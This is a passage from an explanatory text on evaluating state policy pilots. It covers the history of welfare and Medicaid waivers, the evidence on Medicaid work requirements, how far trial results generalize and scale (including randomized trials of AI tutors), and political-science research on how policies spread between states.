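The new law also removed states' reason for running trials. States could now redesign welfare without a waiver, so they no longer had to agree to an evaluation to get permission, and they lost the federal money that had paid half its cost. The U.S. Code also canceled accumulated cost-neutrality debts for states that ended their waivers in time. HHS still paid nine states to continue their evaluations almost unchanged and eight more to continue in modified form, it told Congress in 1998. In 2012 HHS again offered states waivers, this time from the new work rules, if they would evaluate the alternatives. By June 2013 no state had asked for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF)* (2013). A partisan fight over the offer probably discouraged some states,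 but states also had much less need for a waiver than in 1992.

### Medicaid's weaker bargain

In a September 1994 notice, *Medicaid Program; Demonstration Proposals Pursuant to Section 1115(a)*, HHS made a randomized design the preferred approach for most AFDC waivers. For health care, it promised to be flexible and to judge each project separately.

Medicaid waivers also could not cost the federal government extra money, a condition called budget neutrality. For welfare waivers, officials checked this by comparing costs with those of a control group, but for Medicaid they compared a state's spending over about five years with a forecast of what it would have spent without the waiver. HHS acknowledged in the notice that such forecasts were difficult.

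A small error in forecasting Medicaid costs can greatly change how much federal money a state may spend under a waiver. If a state receives $1 billion a year from the federal government for Medicaid and costs would have grown by 5% a year, it would have received about $5.80 billion over the next five years without the waiver. A forecast of 7% growth raises the limit to $6.15 billion, so the state can spend $350 million more and still count as budget neutral. The state has an incentive to argue for the higher figure, and without a control group of patients under the old rules, no one can show that the forecast was wrong or whether the waiver left patients better off.

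There were decent reasons for treating health care differently. When a state moves its whole Medicaid population into private managed-care plans, hospitals and doctors change how they work for everyone, so a few thousand patients left under the old rules would no longer experience the old system. After the fights in California and Florida, HHS also refused to use lotteries to test entitlements, which ruled out taking medical coverage from randomly chosen people who had a right to it. But a state that can't afford to cover everyone can ration places fairly by lottery, as GAIN did. Oregon did this with Medicaid in 2008, and economists used its lottery to measure the effects of coverage.

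*Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that under the flexible approach neither the states nor the federal government fully knew whether demonstrations saved money or improved care. Demonstrations accounted for about a third of Medicaid's spending. The review covered Arizona, Arkansas, California, Indiana, Kansas, Maryland, Massachusetts and New York. Massachusetts was supposed to find out whether up to $690 million in incentive payments to seven hospitals improved care and reduced costs, but after five years its reports contained no conclusions on either.

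The reports were late because federal officials had made the final evaluation due at the end of the demonstration, and states kept renewing their demonstrations. Any state with a renewable pilot could face the same delay. KFF Health News' *Evaluations Of Medicaid Experiments By States, CMS Are Weak, GAO Says* reports that GAO recommended requiring a final report after each approval period, whether or not the state was renewing. Without that requirement, a state like Arizona, which has run its Medicaid program under a waiver for decades, could go that long without a final report.

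The federal government's own evaluations also had problems. In 2014 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs Medicaid, began a study of demonstrations in many states, but had to cut it back considerably, partly because states were slow to hand over their data. CMS also kept evaluation results to itself, so a state deciding whether to copy Massachusetts could not have learned from them. GAO called this a missed opportunity to inform policy.

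HHS agreed with GAO's recommendations, and CMS had already begun in 2017 to change the due dates for final reports. In March 2019, CMS published guidance on evaluating the most disputed waivers, those that attach conditions such as work to Medicaid coverage, with suggested questions, measures and comparison groups. Waiver terms now typically require an interim report when a state applies for renewal and a final report within about 18 months after the approval period ends. This is an improvement, but the final report still tends to arrive after the renewal decision.

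### Arkansas, Georgia and the national work requirement

Work requirements were the hardest test of this system. Earlier administrations had never approved them for Medicaid. The first Trump administration approved them in twelve states, but only Arkansas put them into practice for any length of time, according to the Niskanen Center's *All Hail Medicaid 1115 Waivers, Slayer of Work Requirements*. *Strengthening Medicaid Waiver Evaluations*, from CHIBE, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an independent academic team that was ready to evaluate Kentucky's version, but the requirement never took effect there.

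Arkansas began its Medicaid work requirement in June 2018 with adults aged 30 to 49. Unless exempt, they had to work, study, volunteer or look for work for 80 hours a month and report it to the state, at first only through a website. Anyone who fell short in three months of the year lost coverage until the next January. About 18,000 people lost coverage by the end of 2018. In March 2019 a federal judge stopped the program because HHS had not properly considered whether it would promote Medicaid's main objective of providing medical coverage. The ruling came about two weeks after CMS published guidance on evaluating such programs.

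The best-known estimate of the effect came from outside the state government. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and three other southern states. The requirement applied at first only to people between 30 and 49, so the researchers could compare that group with other Arkansans and check whether the same gap had opened in the other states. Over 18 months of follow-up, they found that the share of people without insurance rose but employment did not. Most of the coverage losses reversed after the court's decision. Of those who had lost Medicaid, about half reported serious trouble paying off medical debt, and 64% had put off taking medicine because of cost.

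The finding on employment needs careful reading. In an earlier paper the same group estimated that more than 95% of the people whom the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. So at most 5 people in 100 could have gone to work because of it. If one in five of them did, employment would have risen by 1 point, and by the rule of thumb used earlier for chatbot licenses, detecting that would take

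16 × (50/1)² = 40,000 people in each group.

The later survey reached 2,706 people, enough to rule out a large increase in employment but not a tiny one. But a large increase was never possible if the 95% figure is roughly right, and the coverage losses were big enough for a survey of this size to detect. Arkansas could have learned the 95% figure from a survey before it sent any notices, without running a trial.

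The welfare trials can't settle the matter either. Most research on work requirements comes from those pre-1996 experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Evidence on the Impact of Work Requirements in Need-Tested Programs*. In Riverside, staff looked for jobs on behalf of people subject to the requirement, and a family that refused to take part lost part of a cash grant. Arkansas mostly required people to report their hours, and those who didn't could lose their health insurance.

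Georgia's program, Pathways to Coverage, added people to Medicaid instead of removing them. From July 2023, adults with incomes up to the poverty line who had not previously qualified could enroll if they documented 80 hours a month of work or similar activities. The state expected about 25,000 people in the first year, and a little over 4,000 enrolled. The shortfall shows that the program was hard to use or little known, but it doesn't show how many people weren't working and how many were working but gave up on the paperwork. Georgia could have tested this by using its own wage records to verify hours for a randomly chosen group of applicants. In 2025 the federal government extended the program to the end of 2026.

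By then Congress had decided the question for most of the country. The budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 requires states that expanded Medicaid to impose an 80-hour monthly requirement on most adults aged 19 to 64 in the expansion group. It also covers programs like Georgia's. States must start by January 1, 2027, less than a month away, though HHS can give those making a good-faith effort until the end of 2028. Supporters regard work as a fair condition for public insurance. The Congressional Budget Office expected the requirement to save more than $300 billion over ten years, largely because millions fewer people would have coverage. Neither argument depends on the requirement raising employment, so the result from Arkansas did not prevent Congress from adopting it.

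The law also bars states from using section 1115 to waive the new requirement. States can still test easier ways of reporting hours, but they can't run a trial in which a control group keeps its coverage without meeting the requirement. As in 1996, a national law made a policy that states were testing into a general rule, and states no longer had to evaluate it as a condition of a waiver.

### Waivers as a way to govern

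Many people never thought of waivers mainly as experiments. Albanese recounts in *The Past, Present, and Future of Section 1115* that when President Kennedy endorsed the 1962 bill, he said it would help make welfare programs "more flexible and adaptable to local needs". A state with many remote villages may need to pay for medical care differently from New Jersey, and the reason is clear without a randomized trial. States have used Medicaid waivers to cover services that Medicaid normally doesn't, offer different services in different regions and insure new groups of people.

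One explanation for the missing evaluations is that the law is outdated. Matt Salo, who led the national association of state Medicaid directors, told KFF Health News that the statute offered no way to make a successful change permanent. A state with a popular and well-tested change therefore had to keep calling it a demonstration. Congress gave Medicare's experimental payment models a separate test for expansion, but Medicaid demonstrations have no equivalent.

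This is a good argument for changing the law so that states can adopt routine variations openly. It is a weaker excuse for not evaluating, because the statute grants flexibility for experiments and because the argument fits some waivers much better than others. Letting a state pay for home care instead of a nursing home carries little risk if patients can choose. Taking away people's insurance because they missed a report is a new policy that could obviously harm them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed work requirements, argued in its *GAO* that GAO's findings made well-designed and timely evaluations even more necessary for waivers of that kind.

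Like federal waivers, state AI programs are used both to relax rules and to learn from the results. A legislature that wants to let clinics use a low-risk scheduling tool forbidden by an old law could simply amend the law. If it runs the change as a pilot instead, it also takes on the job of finding out what the change does.

### Money, deadlines and renewals

The welfare trials became routine because the federal government had money at stake and would not rely on the states' own claims about costs. Few people in an AI pilot have a similar stake. When Utah lets a company renew prescriptions, the state pays little and the company collects the data, so neither loses anything if the benefit is overestimated. A state could create a stake of its own. If some of the patients are on Medicaid, for instance, it could randomly choose which of them to invite to use an AI service, compare the total cost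 of care in the two groups, and charge the company for any extra cost in the invited group. The company would then have as much interest in a fair control group as the state. Like the old federal rule, this arrangement would be biased against services that take a long time to produce savings, so the state would need to allow several years.

HHS's 1994 notice said that waivers should run long enough to test a policy fairly and produce meaningful results before they ended, and that large statewide reforms would typically need five years. Few AI pilots last that long. Utah's 12-month agreements are too short to measure most effects on health. GAIN's three-year results came six years after the first enrollments, and its nine-year results reversed part of the earlier conclusion. AI software may also change several times during a long trial, which would make a five-year study of one version pointless.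 A state would do better to keep the lottery going and review the results for each version as they come in.

The timing of the final report is easier to fix. Under Doctronic's contract, Utah would have to decide whether to grant an extension before receiving the final report, as federal officials did for years with Medicaid.

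## Whether a result in one state holds in another

States that copied Riverside County's welfare program assumed that a result from one place would hold in another, and any state that copies an AI pilot does the same. A pilot's results can be accurate for its own participants and still not hold in the next state, where the residents, agencies and software may all differ. Researchers can use a short formula to correct for one of these differences, the mix of people. The formula also shows what the second state has to assume.

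### Reweighting a result for different people

The method is to sort the pilot's participants into types, estimate the effect on each type, and average those effects using the new state's mix:

effect in the new place = sum over types of (effect on that type × that type's share in the new place).

Suppose an AI assistant that helps people apply for benefits adds 8 successful applications per 100 eligible people in towns but only 2 in the country. In the pilot state, 80% of eligible people live in towns, so the average effect is

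0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

In a second state, only 30% live in towns, and the formula gives

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8.

If the assistant must have an effect of at least 5 to cover its cost, it is worth buying in the pilot state but not in the second, even though it works equally well in both states for people of the same type.

The second state's estimate is also less certain. If the pilot enrolled people in proportion to its state's population, only a fifth of them lived in rural areas, but that fifth must represent 70% of the second state's residents. If outcomes vary as much in rural areas as in towns, the second state's margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as the pilot state's. A pilot meant to inform other states should therefore enroll extra people from groups that are uncommon in its own state.

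*Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005) gives three conditions for the formula to be correct. The pilot must have estimated each type's effect fairly, preferably by random assignment. Every type in the new place must also appear in the pilot, because weighting can't produce a result for people the pilot didn't study. And among people of the same measured type, the effect must not depend on which place they live in.

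That last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose town offices in the pilot state each had a clerk who fixed the assistant's mistakes, but nobody recorded this. The second state has no such clerks, so the effect in its towns is only 4. The second state's true average effect is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6, but the formula gives 3.8.

Anything that is the same for everyone in the pilot state, such as its laws or unemployment rate, causes the same problem. Because these did not vary during the pilot, it provides no evidence of what would happen if they were different, however many people took part.

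In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015) studied how much differences between places matter, using 166 replications of one natural experiment in censuses from around the world. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, so chance affects family size and, through it, whether mothers work. Information about the setting as a whole reduced prediction errors more than information about individuals did. American states differ less than countries do, so the problem is probably smaller for AI pilots. Trials in several states would help, because laws and economies would then vary. A World Bank blog post describes a method by Carlos Flores and Oscar Mitnik that uses results from many sites at once to predict the effect at a new one.

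Hotz and his coauthors also tested their method on four welfare-to-work programs that had run randomized trials in different parts of the United States in the mid-1980s. They started with the control groups, which received none of the programs' services, so if the adjustment worked, people with the same background should have had similar earnings afterward in all four places. Among people who had worked in the year before the trial, adjusting for past earnings and personal characteristics removed many of the differences between places. It worked less well among people who had not worked, apparently because they differed in ways that nobody had measured.

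The predictions for people who received training were about as good as those for the control groups. Hotz and colleagues suspected that the programs were similar enough that their differences did little harm to the predictions at many locations. But the method was weakest for people with little history on record, and AI services are often meant to reach these people, such as the patients in Utah who have no regular doctor.

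A state can run the first part of this test before it buys the AI. It would reweight the pilot's control group to match its own residents, then check whether the reweighted outcomes match those residents' current outcomes. If they differ, the state has little reason to trust the prediction of how its residents would do with the AI. But this check requires a control group, and neither Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot nor Utah's prescription pilot has one.

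### What changes when a program grows

The formula also assumes that a program works the same way for a million people as for a thousand. Hotz and colleagues set this problem aside, but warned that if a program's effects depend on its size, even an experiment on a random sample can give misleading results for the whole population.

**The supply of staff.** Tennessee's Project STAR, which began in 1985, randomly assigned about 11,600 young children at roughly 80 schools to classes of either 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. The economist Alan Krueger later estimated that a child's first year in a small class raised test scores by about 4 percentile points. In 1996 California began paying schools across the state to cut classes in the first four grades from about 30 children to 20.

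Cutting class sizes from 30 to 20 requires 50% more teachers. Tennessee's trial was small enough to staff from the usual supply of teachers, but California had to find tens of thousands more within a few years. The share of teachers without full credentials in the affected grades rose from about 2% to more than 10%. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in 2009 that smaller classes raised scores in California, but that the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset part of the gain, particularly in schools with many poor and minority students.

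Software is almost free to copy, but wider use requires more people to check it. Doctronic needs only a few doctors to review the renewals of 250 patients, and it can pick careful ones. If it renewed a million prescriptions a year and each review took two minutes, full review would take more than 33,000 hours. That is full-time work for about 18 doctors, each reading some 240 renewals a day. They would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes than the pilot's reviewers did.

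**The operator.** *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the same program under two operators. Researchers randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three equal groups. Each school in the first group got an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract, managed by the Kenyan branch of World Vision, an international charity. Each school in the second got an extra teacher on the same kind of contract, managed by the government. The third group got no extra teachers.

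The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. The government's teachers had almost no effect.

Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Schools in the government's group received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer to be paid, which went along with smaller gains. The national teachers' union also fought the government's plan to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, demanding permanent jobs and union wages. Bold and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the dispute made the government's teachers doubt that their jobs depended on how well they taught.

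Kenya's government, under political pressure from outside the education ministry, hired the 18,000 contract teachers in October 2010, four months after the trial began and a year before it ended. The trial's largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came where teachers had higher pay and the school committees overseeing them had training, though few schools tried each version of the contract. The national program left out both features.

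In an AI pilot, the company often trains the users and fixes whatever breaks. A state could use a version of the Kenyan design to find out how much this matters. It would give a third of its offices the tool with the company's support, give another third the tool with only the agency's own help desk, and have the rest wait for it.

**Diluted delivery.** The economist John List calls a program's loss of effect as it grows a "voltage drop". In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), he asks whether a restaurant succeeds because of its chef or its ingredients. The answer matters because a chain can buy more of the same ingredients but can't hire the same chef for forty restaurants.

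The usual problem with educational software is that students don't use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such tools as directed. If a tool raises those students' scores by 0.3 standard deviations and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations. By the sample-size rule of thumb used earlier for chatbot licenses, a trial would need about 71,000 students in each group to detect that gain.

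*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools that had set aside time for it. Nearly half of the students who were supposed to use it on their own never did, and the others averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. An in-person tutor whose job was to keep students engaged added only 1 to 4 minutes.

Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, attribute such results more to practical obstacles than to the technology. Teachers have to solve technical problems and rearrange their lessons without knowing whether the software will help. The team tested a more structured way of using Khan Academy, a website for math practice, in 83 government boarding schools in India and reported "massive" learning gains. That is encouraging for a state willing to pay for the supervision,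 but less so for one that buys only the licenses.

### Four trials of AI tutors

In 2026, researchers reported randomized trials of AI tutors in very different places, with results ranging from a clear gain to a clear loss.

| Setting | What the AI group had | What the comparison group had | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons with Gemini in half of math periods, for eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
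| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy with its AI tutor in daily remedial sessions, over two years | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland, 30 instructors | An optional AI assistant on the course website, for one semester | Similar courses without it | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
| 19 universities, 55 classes | AI tools designed by each class's instructor | The same opportunity a term later | +0.32 |

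Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in one district of Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Teachers set the goals and wrote starter questions, pairs of students worked through them with Gemini, Google's AI, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Google helped run the trial of its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or twice the estimate.

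Each school also had a full-time monitor, who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that Google had asked for, compared with the usual 5%. A government that copied the lessons without the monitors might see much lower use.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who were behind in math. The students had access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Almost every student tried it, but in the second year the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were one- or two-word answers. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student can use the tool well, but "most students don't use it that way".

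The gains were about what we would expect from earlier research on the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. Students got both the tutor and the practice or neither, so the trial can't separate their effects. At roughly $15 per student per year, the program may still be a bargain, but the trial is weak evidence for the AI tutor.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organization's founder, emphasizes a gain of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. The lower figures average over everyone assigned to the program, including students who improved enough to leave it. The 0.14 figure is useful to a parent whose child will attend all year, but a state deciding whether to fund the program should use the lower figures, because some of its students will also leave partway through.

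The University of Maryland had already tried AI assistants in a limited program, and the official in charge of it called the anecdotal reports "pretty good" in the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. According to Barshay, the provost still wanted a study before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which instructors got the tutor and compared the results for 2,379 students. Grades fell, as did participation in online course activities, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

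But the size of the loss is hard to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If all of the harm fell on users, their grades would have dropped by roughly

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

enough to take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. Either having the assistant changed the courses in some way that reached students who never opened it, or part of the gap came from chance. There were only 15 instructors in each group, so a few strict graders could have made a large difference. The trial is good evidence that students mostly ignored the assistant, and much weaker evidence that AI tutoring harms learning.

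In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors in subjects such as statistics and forecasting build AI tools they thought would help their own students, with technical support from the research team. Some made simulated clients for students to interview, and others made coaches that ask questions. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Measures of engagement and student satisfaction did not detectably change.

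Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier negative studies to instructors' freedom to build their own tools, since the other studies imposed one tool on everyone. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Maryland's instructors could also choose the assistant's course materials and switch it from giving direct answers to tutoring, though only two of them ended the term in the tutoring mode. Li's instructors had more help and presumably more enthusiasm. The trials also measured different outcomes, because a course grade can include homework done with a chatbot, while a supervised exam can't. A university could test the explanation by randomly assigning some instructors a standard tool and giving others help to build their own.

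The reweighting formula accounts for some of the disagreement between the school trials. In Sierra Leone, students who started out stronger gained more, by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting skill. Tennessee's students began roughly two thirds of a standard deviation below the average for their grade. Applying the Sierra Leone pattern to them gives

0.258 − 0.67 × 0.195 ≈ 0.13,

half the original effect, though still well above what Tennessee measured. And this treats a weak student in Port Loko District as equivalent to a weak student in Hamilton County, which is just the sort of assumption that can fail.

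Most of the remaining gap between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee results probably comes from how much students used the AI and what the comparison group had. Sierra Leone's comparison classes had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other math software in at least some comparison sessions. Tennessee's 0.06 to 0.08 is the better starting point for an American state predicting the effect in its own remedial classes, because Tennessee's comparison group looks more like the classrooms the state already has.

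### Software that changes after the test

AI products often change during a trial, unlike the contract terms in the Kenya trial. In Sierra Leone, Gemini moved from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro with three weeks left, so the measured effect mixes the effects of both versions. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, partway through the Tennessee trial, and after the trial it rolled out a redesign that starts the tutor automatically during practice. Maryland tested an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model that was several generations old by the end of 2026. A state that buys any of these tools now will get a different product from the one tested.

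Updates don't always matter. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged Khanmigo after the January switch. Google defends letting the model change during a trial on the grounds that a real school would use the latest version. This approach is reasonable for estimating the effect of a product that its maker keeps improving, but it doesn't show whether a particular update helped or hurt.

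A trial can also be designed to add new AI models as they appear. *StudentBench* (2026) did this, randomly assigning students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam.

Medical device regulation partly addresses the problem of updates to AI products. Under guidance that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration finalized in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can get advance approval for a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. A state could write a similar plan into its contract with an AI company.

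For a tool like Utah's, the testing could be fairly quick. Suppose the state keeps 1,000 past renewal requests and runs the new version on all of them. If the new version makes the same decision as the old one on 960, doctors need to review only the other 40, without knowing which version made which decision. If they prefer the old version's decision in 25 cases and the new version's in 15, the update may have made the tool slightly worse, although a split that uneven could easily arise by chance. The main weakness of this test is that stored requests contain only patients' answers to the old version's questions. If the new version asks something different, nobody knows what those patients would have said.

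Even an unchanged model can do worse in a new place, because the records it reads are different. The standard example is a model from the medical records software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model rated the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing at random would give 50%. At the usual alert setting, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

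This kind of failure is more likely for some state tools than others. Utah's prescription AI relies on a national network of pharmacy records, which should look much the same in Arizona. An assistant that checks benefits eligibility depends on each state's rules and case files, so a good accuracy score in one state would mean little in another until someone tested the assistant on local cases.

The way people use a tool can also change over time. They may stop checking it if it is usually right, or lose interest once it is no longer new. The Sierra Leone trial lasted nine weeks and Maryland's one semester, so neither can show what happens in a second year. Tennessee's trial ran for two years, and its gains were concentrated in the second, when students practiced most. This suggests that a one-year pilot can understate the benefits of a program that schools are still learning to run.

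The comparison group is also changing. Maryland's students could use a free chatbot on their phones whether or not their instructor had the university's assistant, so the trial compared the assistant with whatever else students were already using. As more people use AI on their own, the extra benefit of an official tool will probably shrink, and a state that relies on a trial from 2025 may overestimate what its purchase would add.

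## How policies spread between states: learning, imitation and competition

Even when a pilot's result is accurate and would hold in other states, officials there still have to act on it, and they may adopt a program for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. Political scientists call the influence of one government's policy choices on another's "policy diffusion". Since the late 1960s they have tried to work out how much of it comes from learning from results.

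In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) describe four ways policies spread: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. They illustrate learning with a person who sees someone touch a hot burner and avoids it. Economic competition means that officials adopt or reject a policy because customers, residents or businesses might otherwise go to a neighboring place. Imitation means copying a government that officials want to resemble, whatever the policy does. Their example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Coercion means pressure from a higher level of government, as when the threat of losing federal highway money pushed states to raise their drinking ages.

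All four mechanisms could spread an AI program. A state might open an AI prescription service because Utah's doctors rarely objected to the software's renewals. It might also do so because its officials fear losing health companies to Utah, or because its governor wants Utah's reputation for welcoming new technology. Or Congress might decide for every state, much as it did with Medicaid work requirements. The mechanisms should produce different patterns of adoption.

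| Mechanism | Likely next adopter | Timing | Do the first state's results matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | A state with the same problem, near or far | After results appear, and for years afterward | Yes, and bad results should stop the spread |
| Competition | A state that shares a border or an industry with an adopter | For as long as the rival keeps its policy | Only if they move people or money |
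| Imitation | A state that looks up to an adopter | Soon after the first adoption, then fading | No |
| Coercion | Any state under the higher government's power | When the mandate or the money arrives | Only if they swayed the higher government |

Only learning makes the spread of a program depend directly on the quality of the pilot's evidence.

### The yearly adoption model

The political scientist Jack Walker began this line of research in 1969 with a study of 88 state policies. He scored states by how early they tended to adopt policies, then looked for groups of states that adopted them in a similar order. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) explain that later researchers moved away from such general scores, partly because they doubted that different policies and periods were comparable. A score also can't explain why a state adopts a policy in a particular year.

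Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, asked a narrower question: if a state has no lottery, what is the chance that it adopts one this year? The data had one row for each state in each year from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern lottery, to 1986. A state left the data once it adopted. Twenty-seven states did so in that time, so only about 3% of the rows recorded an adoption. The model is

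P(state adopts this year, given that it hasn't yet) = Φ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + cN).

Each *x* is one of the state's own traits, such as the health of its budget, and *N* is the number of bordering states that already have a lottery. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are estimated from the data. Φ turns the sum into a probability, which is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of the sum.

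States were more likely to adopt a lottery in election years and when their residents had higher incomes, and less likely when more residents belonged to fundamentalist churches. Neighboring states with lotteries also made adoption more likely, and had the most influence on states whose politicians already had reasons to want a lottery. In an election year, a state with average finances, income and religious membership had an estimated 1.3% chance of adopting a lottery if no neighbor had one, 4.2% if two did and 23% if six did. In the year after an election, six such neighbors raised the chance to only 6.5%.

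The model doesn't show how neighbors had this influence. Berry and Berry suggested that a nearby lottery gives officials information about its effects, makes an unfamiliar idea easier to defend and leads voters to want one too. It also takes money from a state whose residents cross the border to buy tickets. These effects include learning, imitation and competition, and the single weight *c* combines them. *N* also counts lotteries regardless of how much they raised. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964* followed adoptions up to 2007 and attributed them to regional competition, state finances, politics and lotteries' growing social acceptance.

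### Why neighbors can look influential when they aren't

Suppose ten neighboring rural states with severe doctor shortages each have a 20% chance per year of adopting AI prescription renewals, while the other forty states each have a 2% chance. No state is influenced by what another does. After three years, about five of the ten rural states would have adopted (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%), but only about two of the other forty (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%).

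A map would show a cluster that seems to spread outward. In the fourth year, a rural state that hasn't adopted will typically have several neighbors that have, and its chance of adopting is ten times that of a state elsewhere. A researcher who looked only at neighbors would conclude that they have a large influence, although in this example they have none.

Berry and Berry's model guards against this by including the state's own traits. If the researcher adds the doctor shortage to the model, the apparent effect of neighbors should shrink to nearly zero. But this works only for measured traits. If a company's lobbyists visited only the ten rural states, and the data don't record the visits, the lobbyists' influence will look like an effect of neighbors.

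Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that states learning only from their own experiments can produce many of the patterns that researchers had taken as signs of states learning from one another. In notes on their article, *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Brown considers this its most important point, because it meant that nobody yet had evidence for or against the idea that states act as laboratories for each other. Brown also found the article's proposed tests so subtle that researchers might be unable to use them.

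### Separating the mechanisms

Shipan and Volden looked for a policy on which the mechanisms would leave different traces, and chose smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The restrictions covered government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to tobacco. For each city and year, they measured

- the share of the state's population that already lived under a local restriction of the same kind (learning);
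- the population of cities within 10 miles that had no such restriction, relative to the city's own population (competition, because diners might drive there to smoke);
- whether the nearest bigger city had adopted the restriction (imitation);
- whether the state had its own law, and whether it barred cities from passing theirs (coercion).

All four measures predicted adoption in the expected direction. A state law that barred local action cut the odds of a city restriction by 94%. When the model left out the other mechanisms, a city's odds of adopting tripled if its nearest bigger neighbor had adopted. With all four included, the odds rose by only about 60%, because much of the apparent imitation coincided with adoption across the state. When Shipan and Volden measured everything two years earlier, the bigger neighbor's effect fell to about 28%, as we would expect if imitation happens quickly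 or not at all. Learning and competition lost less than a quarter of their strength. Larger cities also seemed to learn more from others and depend less on imitation.

The weak point in Shipan and Volden's study is its measure of learning, which captures only the opportunity to learn. A city scores high if many people elsewhere in its state live under a restriction, even if nobody has studied what the restriction did. Shipan and Volden defended the measure for smoking laws because research had found that the laws worked and cities had rarely repealed them. They accepted that without such evidence it would be harder to tell what cities had learned.

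The same measure would be less informative for AI pilots. A researcher who applied it to chatbots in state offices would count programs as opportunities to learn even though their main result is employees' own estimates of the time they saved.

### Whether states copy what worked

A better test of learning needs a measure of each state's results. Volden (2006) used one in *States as Policy Laboratories* to study changes states made to their children's health insurance programs between 1998 and 2001. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain the design in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*. Each row of data is a pair of states in a given year. For example, the researcher records whether Ohio changed its program in 1999 to look more like Oregon's, then checks whether states make such changes more often when the other state's program is succeeding.

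Volden reported strong evidence that states copied successful policies. Success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for those that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. States also copied those with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors. The finding about agencies is discouraging for AI pilots, because agencies run many of them without a legislative vote.

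Comparing states in pairs can make independent decisions look like copying. Fifty states form 2,450 ordered pairs a year (50 × 49), but only 50 governments are making decisions. If Ohio let more families into its program for its own reasons, the data would show it moving toward every state that already had looser rules. If those states insured more children because they were richer, Ohio would appear to be copying their success. Researchers can adjust for wealth, but not for everything that makes a state's program look good.

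*When the smoke clears* also found that states were more likely to copy the antismoking laws of states that had limited youth smoking, especially if their own legislatures were more professional or their own cities had already tried such laws. This suggests that interpreting another state's evidence takes skill and experience, which many new state AI offices have had little time to build.

States can also learn from failures. According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, Volden compared pairs of states with similar welfare-to-work policies and found that a state was more likely to drop a policy that had already failed in the other state. The effect was far weaker when the two states were more than 70 points apart on an ideology scale.

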